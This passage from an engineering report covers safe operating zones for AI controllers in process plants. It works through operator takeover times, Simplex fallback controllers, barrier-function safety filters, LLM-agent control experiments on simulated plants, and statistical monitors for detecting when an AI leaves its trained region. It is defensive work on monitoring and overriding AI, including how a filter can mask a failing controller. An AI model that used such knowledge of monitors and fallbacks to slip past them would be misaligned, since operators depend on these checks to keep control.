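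Leave out the interlock at eight metres for a moment, so that the first automatic protection is the trip at nine, or 90% of the tank's height. Suppose the level can rise by 1% a minute. Detection takes one minute, takeover ten, and the operator's action needs two more to stop the rise, which makes 13 minutes in total. The ten minutes is an assumption, and a plant should time its own operators. The sensor may be wrong by 2%. Then:

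G = 90 − 1 × 13 − 2 = 75

The AI may act alone up to 75%. If a failure could make the level rise by 3% a minute, that limit would be 90 − 39 − 2 = 49%. This is below the tank's setpoint of 50% and well below the 60% that the level may reach in normal running, so the AI would be outside its green zone while nothing was wrong with the tank. A person therefore cannot be the safeguard against that failure, and the plant needs an automatic fallback.

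The next table repeats the calculation for other rates and includes the interlock at 80% again. The automatic fallback avoids the ten-minute takeover but still needs three minutes for detection and for its action to take effect.

| Fastest rise | Person takes over before the 90% trip | Person takes over before the 80% interlock | Automatic fallback acts before the 80% interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
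| 0.5% a minute | Green ends at 81.5% | 71.5% | 76.5% |
| 1% a minute | 75% | 65% | 75% |
| 2% a minute | 62% | 52% | 72% |
| 3% a minute | 49% | 39% | 69% |

By this calculation, a green band that ends at six metres is safe at 1% a minute, with half a metre to spare, but not at 2%. The highest safe rate is 18 ÷ 13, or about 1.4% a minute. The tank's ordinary alarm at seven metres cannot replace the boundary, because at 1% a minute it sounds at most ten minutes before the interlock, and the operator needs 13. If the calculation used EEMUA's minimum of 20 minutes instead of the assumed ten, green would have to end at 55%.

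A fixed boundary is cautious because it is always set for the worst-case rate, even when the level is falling. A boundary based on both the level and how fast it is changing could let the AI act alone over a wider range, but it would take more calculation.

Akintoye and Harrow turn the sum round to find how much time an existing alarm gives:

time to limit = (limit − alarm setting) ÷ rate of change

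They estimated the time available for several faults on a column that recovers xylene, a petrochemical, and then checked the results in a dynamic simulation. In one fault, a valve closed and blocked the vapour leaving the column. The time available was well short of 20 minutes, even though the normal pressure was 0.6 bar above atmospheric, the alarm was at 0.9 and the design limit was at 5.3. The same was true of a compressor that overheated when it lost its refrigerant, and of a column sump that drained. They concluded that none of these alarms could count as a safety layer. On such equipment, a yellow zone that relies on a person taking over would fail in the same way.

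Even an operator with enough time will sometimes fail. Fialkowski and colleagues reproduce typical figures from IEC 61511, in which the chance of failure is one in ten for an operator responding to an alarm and 50% to 100% for a person under stress. A well-placed boundary therefore reduces how often the interlock has to act, but can't replace the interlock.

The operator also needs a working means to act. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives no credit for a response that relies on the equipment assumed to have failed. If the inlet valve has stuck open, for example, someone or something has to stop the feed pump instead. The response can't rely on a failed sensor either. A 2% allowance covers ordinary measuring error, but a gauge that has stuck, as at Buncefield, could be wrong by any amount.

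### The same rule at sea

Designers of autonomous ships face a similar problem, since a ship may steer itself for hours while its crew sleep or a remote operator watches other vessels. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, written at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, compare two times. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, grasp the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe. Both refer to the same specific scenario, and the operator may be away from the controls only if:

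T_DL > T_MR

A ship system's operational envelope is the set of conditions and scenarios it is designed for, together with who is responsible for each task under them. It adds this division of responsibility to the operational design domain used for cars. Lloyd's Register's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* finds the term still ambiguous and proposes a refined version.

In plant terms, T_MR is close to the takeover time, and T_DL to the time to limit. The match isn't exact, because T_MR ends when the operator is ready to act, and the action then takes time to work, as when a ship turns or a tank stops filling. A plant that used the inequality would have to set its deadline early enough to allow for that delay. The formula for G counts the delay separately.

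In Rødseth and colleagues' ship example, the controller signals the operator to intervene when traffic becomes too dense, and keeps steering in the meantime. If the operator doesn't respond by the deadline, the controller puts the ship in a "minimum risk condition", such as stopping and holding position. Approval requests in a yellow zone need the same kind of deadline and fallback, because a request that can sit unanswered while the tank fills gives no protection.

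An earlier paper, Fjørtoft and Rødseth's *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, deals with a difficulty that AI creates. There may be situations where nobody knows beforehand whether the automation will find a solution. No one can calculate a deadline for these, because it is unclear when, or whether, the operator will be needed. The paper suggests that designers either limit how long the automation may try before it calls the operator, or make the operator responsible from the start. Once they have done one or the other for every doubtful situation, each has a known deadline, and the paper calls the result "constrained autonomy". For a plant, the second option means putting everything outside the trained region in the yellow zone.

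The response times in both papers are rough. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggest ten seconds for an operator who is already supervising, two minutes for one busy with other tasks and ten minutes for one who may be asleep. A year later, Rødseth and colleagues suggested about 20 minutes for a sleeping crew. On a tank that rises by 1% a minute, those ten extra minutes would shrink the green zone by a metre.

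### Where one margin is not enough

A real process has many variables, each with its own time before it reaches a limit. Rødseth and colleagues take the shortest deadline among all the ship's functions, and a plant can do the same. If the level will reach its limit in 28 minutes and the temperature in eight, the operator has eight minutes to act.

That works only if engineers can estimate each time separately. In a reactor, heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat. Suppose the temperature is rising by 1°C a minute, the limit is 30°C away, and that rate doubles with every 10°C rise. The reactor reaches the limit in less than 13 minutes, whereas simple division gives 30. (These figures are invented too.) Akintoye and Harrow ran their simulations to capture this behaviour, and the simulated time is the one to use for a reactor.

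Variables that move together also slow the operator down, because each sets off its own alarms and the person has to work out which one is the cause. Fialkowski and colleagues suggest that if a console averages more than 12 alarms an hour, or has more than ten alarms in ten minutes for over 5% of the time, it may be wrong to assume that the operator's response reduces risk at all. The takeover time in the formula should therefore be based on an hour with many alarms, when the AI is most likely to hand over.

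During start-up and shutdown, the ordinary limits may not make sense. A tank filling from empty starts below its green band, and its level is supposed to rise quickly. Engineers need either separate boundaries for each phase or a rule that people run these phases. Rødseth and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for ships, in which the bridge may be unmanned at night in good weather but is fully manned in port. A plant new to AI control would do well to start the same way, using the green zone only during steady running, because start-ups are rarer and the AI will have less data on them.

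Equipment also ages, and almost every term in the formula changes with it. Corrosion thins a vessel's wall and lowers the pressure it can bear, valves close more slowly, and sensors drift. As Inspectioneering points out, staying inside the integrity operating windows should make the damage predictable, but not necessarily slow. AIChE notes that engineers can build the windows into assessments of whether worn equipment is still fit for service, which typically cover a set period. Because equipment keeps aging, a green boundary should also have an expiry date, and engineers should recalculate it after each inspection.

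Shrinking the green zone too far in response to this uncertainty can lengthen the takeover time that the boundary was meant to allow for. If green ended at 55% while the level normally drifts up to 60%, the AI would keep handing control to operators when the tank was healthy. The plant would lose much of the automation it paid for, and the operators would learn that most handovers mean nothing. Fialkowski and colleagues say that as the share of false alarms climbs towards half, operators' response falls towards zero.

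It is often better to change the plant. Lowering the setpoint by half a metre would keep the normal drift inside a 55% boundary, though it would bring the outflow pump closer to running dry. Slowing the fastest possible rise helps more, because the boundary has to allow for that rise during every minute of the response. If a narrower feed pipe cut the worst case from 3% to 1% a minute, the boundary that gives a person time to act before the interlock would move from 39% to 65%. A software limit on how fast the AI may open the valve wouldn't have the same effect, because it wouldn't slow the rise if the valve stuck open.

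## Calculating which states can still be recovered

An inlet valve takes time to close, and the tank's level keeps rising until the inflow has dropped to match the outflow. The controller may therefore be able to keep one tank below its trip point but not another tank at the same level.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which a fallback controller can still keep the plant within its limits. The fallback is a simpler, well-understood controller that takes over when the AI is disconnected. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) requires that, from any state in the region, the fallback can keep all later states in the region too. Some states inside the safe operating envelope fail this test because the fallback can no longer keep the plant undamaged, even though no damage has occurred yet.

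### Level and speed together

Call the level h, as a percentage of the tank's height, and suppose it is rising at v percentage points a minute. The fallback closes the inlet valve as fast as the valve will travel, which takes a off the rate of rise each minute. The rise stops after v/a minutes. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so the level climbs a further v²/(2a). If the interlock at 80% is left out again, the limit is the trip at 90%, and the tank is recoverable if:

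h + v²/(2a) ≤ 90

When the level gauge reads 70%, whether the tank can still be recovered depends on how fast the level is rising. With a valve for which a is 0.5, a level rising at 4% a minute climbs another 16 points over eight minutes and peaks at 86%. At 5% a minute, it would climb another 25 points and peak at 95%, so it passes the trip point after about five and a half minutes.

With this valve, the highest recoverable level falls from 89% at a rise of 1% a minute to 81% at 3% and 65% at 5%. No pair of fixed limits can match that curve. If the AI may act whenever the level is below 80% and rising by less than 5% a minute, it may act on a tank at 79% that is rising at 4.9%. That tank's level would peak at 103%, above the top of the tank. Lowering the level limit to 65% removes the danger, but then the AI may not act on a tank holding steady at 70%.

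*The Separator, a Two-Phase Oil and Water Gravity CPS Separator Testbed* (2020) describes a test rig that is considered unsafe when the liquid level, including its overshoot, exceeds 80% of the tank's capacity.

The region also depends on which fallback the plant has and how soon it starts. If the fallback is a gently tuned PID controller that closes the valve at half the speed, a is 0.25, and the tank at 70% and rising 4% a minute would peak at 102%. If the fast fallback starts one minute late, the level has reached 74% and will peak at exactly 90%. A person who needs ten minutes to take over would be too late at that rate.

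Sudden failures are harder to allow for. A tank holding steady at 70% is comfortably recoverable. But if its outflow pump stops and the level immediately starts rising by 5% a minute, the tank leaves the recoverable region without warning. The remedy is to test credible failures in advance, as grid operators do for their alert state.

### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

The Simplex architecture uses the recoverable region to decide when to take control from an AI. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its parts. A high-performance controller, here the AI, normally runs the process. The fallback is a high-assurance controller, which may perform less well but which engineers design to be stable and safe. A decision module switches to the fallback if the AI's action may lead to unsafe behaviour, and switches back when the system is safe and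 stable. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

*GURU* (2026) traces the design to work Sha published in 2001 and lists flight control and spacecraft among its later uses. Engineers in those fields call the general approach runtime assurance. It appeals to users of learned controllers because it doesn't require anyone to prove that the AI is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says complete verification of realistic learned systems is still out of reach and recommends enforcing limits while the system runs.

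The decision module runs at intervals, so at each check it takes the present state, works out the worst state the AI could produce before the next check, and determines whether the fallback could still recover from there. Suppose the tank is at 70% and rising at 4% a minute, and the AI could open the valve as fast as the fallback could close it. If the module checks every quarter minute, the AI could raise the level to 71.0% and the rate of rise to 4.125% a minute before the next check, and the fallback could still hold the peak to 88%. If the module checks only every half minute, the peak could be 90.1%. This state is therefore safe to leave with the AI only under the faster check.

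A common shortcut, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, is to shrink the region by a fixed margin. Engineers calculate the margin by multiplying the state's maximum rate of change by the time between checks, and they switch once the state is within that margin of the edge.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought on how thoroughly engineers must verify the fallback. One puts the burden of proof on the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, while the other makes no assumptions about the fallback. A plant's fallback is often a PID loop that has run the unit for years, which makes the first approach seem more natural. But years of normal operation are little evidence of how that loop would cope with a tank at 70% and rising fast, which is when the AI would hand it over.

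*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design covers only faults in the complex controller, and that the system stays safe only if the fallback and the decision module run correctly. If the inlet valve sticks, *a* drops to zero and the fallback can't recover from any rising level by closing the valve, so it needs another way to act, such as stopping the feed pump.

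The fallback can take over when the error passes a simple threshold. In *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026), any controller may run the process in a safe region if its commands stay within the permitted range. Past the threshold, plain feedback control interrupts both the controller and its learning.

Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, arranged the two controllers almost the other way round. They used a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test plant with 41 measurements. The conventional controller is always active, and a learned controller adds a correction to its output when a statistical model classes the state as abnormal. The plant receives the sum of the two outputs, so a large enough learned correction could cancel the output of the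 conventional controller, which the paper describes as a safety net. The arrangement also gives the AI more influence in abnormal states, where LNS Research would usually give it less.

### Reachability analysis

The tank calculation assumed exact values for the level, its rate of change and the valve. Reachability analysis replaces each value with a range and calculates every state the process could reach.

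Suppose the level reading may be wrong by one percentage point and the rate by 0.2. Suppose also that changes in the flow that no sensor measures could offset up to 0.05 of the valve's 0.5. The worst case starts at 71% and 4.2% a minute, with the valve slowing the rise by only 0.45 each minute:

71 + 4.2² ÷ (2 × 0.45) = 90.6

The single-value calculation gave a peak of 86%, but the set of reachable states includes some above 90%, so the fallback should already have taken over. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* applies the same test to a self-driving car. The safety controller takes over if any state the car could reach overlaps with an obstacle or any position an opposing vehicle could reach.

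The result is only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate it. The rate of rise is a weak point because most tanks have no sensor for it, so the software has to calculate it from successive level readings. If two readings a minute apart can each be wrong by half a percentage point, a calculated rise of 4 points could really be 5, and the tank is recoverable at 4 but not at 5. Averaging over a longer time gives a steadier figure, but one that lags behind the current rate. The ranges should be wide enough to cover this uncertainty, even though widening them shrinks the green zone.

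Engineers can also calculate the recoverable states in advance. They divide each variable into steps, then work backwards from the states that break a limit, marking every state from which the fallback cannot avoid breaking one. The zone monitor then just looks up the present state in the resulting table. With 100 steps for each variable, the table for the tank's level and speed needs only 10,000 entries, but a table for six variables needs a trillion. The simulated reactor and distillation column described below together have 41 variables that change over time, so even ten steps for each would require 10⁴¹ entries.

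For larger plants, engineers therefore use simpler shapes that fit inside the true region. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* uses an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where x lists the plant's variables and P is a matrix of constants. Even with dozens of variables, checking this inequality takes at most a few thousand multiplications, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. But an ellipsoid rarely fills the true region, so the AI will sometimes have to give up control of a plant that the fallback could easily have recovered. This is safe, but if it happens often, it causes the same problem for operators as false alarms.

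### Correcting an action with a barrier function

Simplex either accepts the AI's action or replaces the AI. A control barrier function makes it possible to change the action just enough to keep the plant recoverable.

The function, written b(x) here, is positive inside the chosen region, zero at its edge and negative outside. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition that an action u must satisfy:

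∇b(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(b(x)) ≥ 0

Here f(x) is how the process would change by itself and g(x)u is what the action adds. The first term is therefore the speed at which b is changing. The function α is zero at the edge of the region and grows inside it, so b may fall quickly when the plant is far from the edge, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once it arrives. A safety filter then picks the permitted action closest to the AI's:

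minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² over all u that satisfy the condition

For the rising tank with a = 0.5, a suitable function is b = 90 − h − v², which is the distance between the predicted peak and the trip point. Let u be the change in the rate of rise each minute, from −0.5 with the valve closing at full speed to +0.5 with it opening at full speed. With α(b) = 0.5b, the condition becomes u ≤ b/(4v) − 0.5. For a level rising at 4% a minute, it gives these limits:

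| Level | b | Highest u allowed | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | +0.5 | Anything |
| 60% | 14 | +0.375 | Open the valve at up to three-quarters speed |
| 70% | 4 | −0.25 | Close the valve at half speed or faster |
| 74% | 0 | −0.5 | Close the valve at full speed |

If the AI proposes to leave the valve where it is at 70%, the filter closes it at half speed instead. If the AI proposes to close it at three-quarters speed, the filter changes nothing.

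*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* says the main challenge is finding a valid function, given the limits on what the equipment can do. In the tank example, an obvious choice, the distance to the trip point (b = 90 − h), fails because it leaves out how fast the level is rising. At a rise of 4% a minute and the same α, the condition holds until the level reaches 82%. By then the tank will peak at 98% even with the valve closing at full speed, so the first warning comes eight points too late.

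When nobody can write down a valid function, software can learn one from data. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara, 2025) trains functions on recorded data to avoid both unsafe states and states unlike those in the data, where the filter itself would be unreliable. A learned filter, like the AI, therefore has a limited region covered by its training. If both learned from the same plant records, they are likely to fail on the same unfamiliar feed.

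*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the whole filter by trial and error. The reward includes a fixed penalty for breaking a limit and a second penalty that grows with the square of the change to the original command. Penalties discourage violations during training but don't rule them out, so someone still has to verify the finished filter. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes statistical safety, where the process stays within its limits on average, from hard safety, where it does so at every step. According to the survey, process plants typically need hard safety both during and after training, but standard methods mostly provide statistical safety, and only after training.

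### Blocking, correcting or handing over

Blocking suits actions that either happen or don't, such as diverting the inflow to another tank. If the diversion is blocked, the process carries on as before. Blocking can be useless for the inlet valve, because the valve stays in its last position. If the tank is at 70% and filling at 4% a minute, it leaves the recoverable region in one minute.

Correction suits continuous adjustments. It preserves the AI's performance for as long as possible, but it requires a model of how each action affects the process, and its calculation has to finish at every step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that safety filters can chatter, and favors Simplex for systems with little computing power. Chattering is rapid switching near the edge of the region, which would wear out the tank's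 inlet valve.

Handing over to the fallback is better when the AI's proposals have stopped being useful, because the smallest correction that meets the limits leaves a bad proposal as bad as those limits allow. The plant loses some performance under the fallback, and switching controllers can disturb the process.

A safety filter that constantly corrects a failing AI can make it look competent. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) tested a filter on a real car with a person driving round an oval track. Near the edge of the track, the filter added up to 0.6 radians, about 34 degrees, to the driver's steering. In one stretch the driver failed to get round a bend and the filter kept the car on the track, so someone who saw only the car's path would have learned little about how well the person was driving.

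If the AI kept letting the tank level rise too fast, the filter would keep the level below 90%. The operator would see a process within its limits and could miss that the filter was running it. That tank belongs in yellow, because the AI has shown that it isn't competent in those conditions and because any error in the filter's model could now directly cause a trip.

The size and frequency of the filter's corrections should therefore help to set the zone, but they aren't enough on their own. A good controller may deliberately run close to a limit, where the plant earns most, and the filter will then make many small corrections. It is more informative to compare the corrections with those made during the acceptance tests. If the filter changed one command in a hundred during the tests and now changes one in five, something about the plant or the AI has changed.

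A lack of corrections is weaker evidence. The filter reacts only to the limits written into it, so an AI that keeps the level safe but spoils the product gets no corrections. The filter also can't correct for foam that makes the level gauge read high if it relies on the same gauge.

### Simulating a language model's proposal first

Language-model agents tend to propose actions such as starting a standby pump or changing several setpoints, for which engineers seldom have a barrier function. Such actions are usually tested in a simulation instead. *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024) divides the work among several agents. An operator agent proposes an action, a digital twin (a simulation of the plant) predicts the result, and a validator agent judges that result. If it is unacceptable, a reprompter agent gives the operator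 agent feedback for another attempt. After a set number of failures, the safety system overrides the agents.

Their test was much simpler. For 40 minutes, the agents had to switch a small laboratory heater off above 27°C and on below 25°C. The test used no digital twin, and the validator only checked each command against that rule. GPT-3.5 was right 60% of the time at first and 85% after reprompting. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 99.6% to 99.8%.

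The temperature was outside the range for about 16 minutes with GPT-3.5, nearly 20 with GPT-4o, and 22 with GPT-4, despite GPT-4's 96% accuracy. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute GPT-4's result to its slow replies, but slowness can't explain GPT-4o's result, because GPT-4o made more decisions than any other model. The rule itself is probably the cause, since it applies only after the temperature has passed 27°C, and the heater keeps giving off heat after it is switched off. The validator checked whether each command was correct for the current temperature, when it should have checked where the temperature would peak.

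Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tried two further tasks in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*. In the first, agents had to find a valid route from a fault state to normal operation on randomly generated maps of up to 25 states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always succeeded within five reprompts. A small Llama model succeeded 30% of the time on the largest maps, and the weaker models often repeated routes that the prompt told them to avoid. An ordinary search algorithm would solve these maps every time, so the task tests the agents' reliability more than their usefulness.

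In the second task, agents controlled two heaters while a fan cooled one of them. GPT-3.5's average error was 1.03 degrees on the real equipment, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller, and 0.62 in simulation, compared with 0.21. Decisions on the real heaters took 34 seconds on average, and the temperature kept changing in the meantime, which led to more reprompting. The models also made physics mistakes, such as ignoring heat losses. One prediction was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. These models are now old, but their errors show why the prediction should come from a simulator rather than the language model.

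In later work, *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) put a simulator in the loop and tested two small models on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated stirred reactor. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in all 60 runs on the mixing unit and 28 of 30 on the reactor, while GPT-4o mini succeeded in 51 and 23 respectively. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o mini succeeded in four runs out of ten, and none of the runs that needed reprompting recovered. Feedback can fix a small mistake, but a model that has misunderstood the fault may keep proposing variations of the same wrong action. After five reprompts, a fixed fallback policy took over. *From Detection to Action* also notes that a digital twin can test actions only against faults that someone has already modelled.

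*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It simulates a plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column, with eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms and 11 protective interlocks that the agents could not bypass. Each combination of model and checking method was tested on 20 scenarios, each with one to three faults. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The table gives the number of stops with agents.

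| Model | No check | Second language-model call reviews | Digital twin | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding once per event | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, once per event | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, once per event | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, once per event | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

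The fixed rules check that the evidence an agent cites is in the plant's records, and that the agent has named the hazard, has the authority to act and has followed the procedure, but they don't predict what an action will do. They still did about as well as the simulation, and much better with Llama. One reason may be that the required form prompts a weak model to act. Without a check, Llama did nothing when a single pump failed, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. Review by a second call to the same language model looks like the weakest safeguard, since it made things worse in two of the five rows.

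In one test, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. Without the digital twin to check its action, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, when it would have run for 46 with no intervention. With the digital twin, the agent reduced the plant's throughput and the column's need for liquid from the drum, which kept the plant running until the leak ended. In a smaller follow-up on selected failures, the larger GPT-5 mini also repeatedly proposed drawing more liquid from a draining drum in several trials.

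These results make the digital twin look better than it would in a real plant, for two reasons. The twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, which is impossible with a real plant, and the simulated plant's clock stopped while the agents were deciding. With GPT-5 nano deciding once per event, a decision took 118 seconds on average with the twin and 28 seconds with the fixed rules. If a tank is at 70% and rising by 4 percentage points a minute, its predicted peak is 88% after a 28-second wait and 94% after a 118-second wait, so an action that was safe when the simulation began would come too late.

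In four of the 20 scenarios, the column's condenser lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. A combination might have worked, but they did not test any in that analysis. Without intervention, the plant stopped between 9 and 13 minutes after the first of these faults, less than the 20 minutes that EEMUA's guide recommends for an operator's response. If no combination works either, the calculation is useful because it allows an early, controlled shutdown before the interlocks stop the plant abruptly.

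## Detecting that the plant or the AI has left the green zone

The calculations so far use the plant's true state, but the zone monitor has only sensor readings. It must use them to detect two problems. The plant may be moving towards a limit, as when the tank passes six metres on its usual feed. Or the AI may be in conditions it was never trained on, as when the feed foams while the tank level holds steady at five metres. A check that catches one problem can miss the other.

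### Limits, rates and time to limit

The simplest check compares a reading with a fixed limit. A rate check compares successive readings and flags a rise that is too fast. Dividing the reading's remaining distance to the limit by its rate of change gives the time to limit. Vyas and Mercangöz's monitor calculates this time continually in a simulated acetone plant, but they treat it as a short-range indicator rather than a validated prediction because the rate may change.

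Limit alarms are rarely false, but they miss many disturbances. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) added artificial disturbances to recorded data from a test loop that circulates liquid sodium. A limit alarm raised no false alarms, but its median detection rate was zero at the three milder levels of severity and 11% at the most severe. Most of the disturbances kept each reading within its permitted range, so they could not trigger the alarm. A plant still needs limit alarms because they are the most direct sign that the process is in trouble, but they don't show whether the AI is operating in familiar conditions.

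### Unusual combinations of readings

An inlet valve that is further open than usual is not a concern if the inflow is also higher. If the inflow is lower, the pipe may be blocked or the flow meter faulty, even though each reading is ordinary by itself. Multivariate statistics can detect such combinations, usually through principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns in which variables normally move together.

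Engineers start with data from normal running and rescale each variable so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. PCA finds the patterns, P, that account for most of the variation. For each new set of rescaled readings, z, the monitor calculates:

t = zP

T² = tΛ⁻¹tᵀ

Q = ‖z − tPᵀ‖²

The scores t give the plant's position along each pattern, and Λ contains the normal variance of each score. Hotelling's T² therefore measures how far the plant has moved along its usual patterns. Q, the squared prediction error, measures what those patterns don't explain.

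Suppose the monitor tracks only the valve opening and the inflow, which have a correlation of 0.9, and keeps one pattern. If the data follow a bell curve, about 1% of normal readings will exceed a T² of 6.6, and about 1% will exceed a Q of 0.66.

| Valve opening | Inflow | T² | Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.1 | 0 | Normal |
| +3 | +3 | 9.5 | 0 | The usual pattern, but unusually far along it |
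| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | A broken pattern, such as a blocked pipe |

Vyas and Mercangöz's monitor tracks 42 variables, including the outputs of the eight ordinary controllers, and keeps 23 patterns. The textbook limit for T² was 42.1, but more than 1% of the normal training data exceeded it, so they raised the limit to 67.9. The monitor also ranks the variables by how much each contributes to the score, which gives the operator a place to start looking.

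These statistics measure how far current readings are from the data the engineers chose. A monitor fitted to data from normal running will reveal faults. To detect that the AI has left its trained region, engineers should fit the monitor to the AI's own training data, which can be quite different. That data may include simulated overflows that don't appear in a year of quiet plant records, and it may lack feeds that the plant has handled. Even a monitor fitted to the right data won't detect a change that no sensor measures. For example, a new feed may give normal readings until it starts to foam.

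A fault detector for a plant that runs in several modes needs data from each, because a detector trained in one mode isn't guaranteed to work in another. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) points this out for the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. Faults can also be harder to detect when many units are monitored together. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) describes a test on ten copies of that plant, where the fault was harder to detect because it occurred in only one. A separate monitor for each unit would probably reduce this problem.

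### Comparing predictions with measurements

A monitor can also predict each reading from the other readings and the AI's commands, then subtract the prediction from the measurement. If the flow meters imply that the tank is filling by 0.2% a minute and the level gauge shows 1%, the difference is 0.8 percentage points a minute. A difference well above the normal error means that the plant or a sensor is faulty or the prediction model is inaccurate, but it doesn't identify which. If the prediction comes from the simulator used to train the AI, a large difference may also mean that the plant no longer behaves like the one the AI learned to control.

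*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors on Tennessee Eastman data. One uses linear regression to predict each variable from all the others. When the temperature of the condenser's cooling water changed, this detector classified 99.7% of samples correctly, compared with 16% for a form of PCA and 41% for separate limits on each sensor. Feedback control is a likely reason for the gap, because the controller adjusts the cooling until the temperatures return to normal, after which only the valve position looks abnormal. But a neural network that also makes predictions, using sequences of past readings, classified only 29% of samples correctly on the same fault, so prediction alone doesn't explain the regression's success.

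Disagreement among several models is another sign of unfamiliar conditions. Engineers might train five models on the same data from different random starting points, then give all five the current readings. Their forecasts of the tank's level in ten minutes might range from 52% to 54% on the usual feed, but from 48% to 70% on foaming feed, because the training data did not constrain their forecasts for those conditions. The monitor uses this spread as its score. A wide spread is good evidence that the conditions are new, but a narrow spread is weaker evidence that they are familiar, since models trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

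### Choosing a threshold

Each of these methods produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before the AI loses the green zone. Conformal prediction offers a way to set that threshold from data. Engineers set aside n normal readings that the detector didn't train on and calculate their scores. A new reading with score s then gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of set-aside scores at or above s) ÷ (n + 1)

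A new reading that scores higher than all 999 set-aside readings gets a p-value of 0.001. If the monitor flags every reading with a p-value of 0.01 or less, it will on average flag no more than 1% of normal readings, however good or bad the detector is. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, the p-values are valid if the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Plant readings are not exchangeable, because the level now depends on the level a minute ago and because equipment ages. The method also does not limit missed faults. A detector that assigned random scores would meet the 1% limit on false alarms but miss nearly every fault.

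Even a 1% false alarm rate produces about 14 false alarms a day when a test runs every minute, or 1,440 times a day. For readings every 30 seconds, Blakely calculates about 29 a day at 1% and three at 0.1%.

A common remedy is to raise an alarm only after three flags in a row. This helps less than it would if false flags were independent, because in process data a disturbance that causes one false flag usually lasts long enough to cause the next. With independent errors, the chance of three together would be 0.01³, or one in a million, which is roughly one false alarm every two years. But suppose a flagged minute has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The day's 14 flags then arrive in about three runs, and 64% of runs last at least three minutes. That leaves nearly two false alarms a day, down from 14.

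Waiting for the third flag delays detection by two minutes. In the formula for the green boundary, that delay lowers the limit from 75% to 73% if the tank level can rise by 1% a minute, and from 49% to 43% if it can rise by 3%. Vyas and Mercangöz use the same rule with a reading every half minute, so the delay is one minute. On standard Tennessee Eastman data, which has a reading every three minutes, the delay would be six minutes.

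The rule can also delay detection of a real fault that comes and goes, because the count restarts each time the monitored statistic falls back below its limit. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) gives an example from Tennessee Eastman, in which several methods' squared prediction error kept falling below the limit after the fault had started.

A plant can use different rules for different checks. The tank at 70% and rising by 4% a minute leaves the recoverable region within a minute, so level and rate checks have to trigger almost immediately. A novelty check on a steady tank can usually wait for the third flag. The threshold for returning to green should be stricter than the one for leaving it (hysteresis), or the plant will keep switching between green and yellow.

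### Tests on simulated and real plants

Results on Tennessee Eastman make detection look easier than it is. Most studies leave out three of its 20 faults because researchers widely regard them as undetectable, according to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026). Ammar Khodja and colleagues' results also omit them. Their regression method was at least 89% accurate for 12 of the remaining 17 faults and 65% to 70% accurate for the other five. They set limits at three standard deviations, which would give about 0.3% false alarms on normally distributed data.

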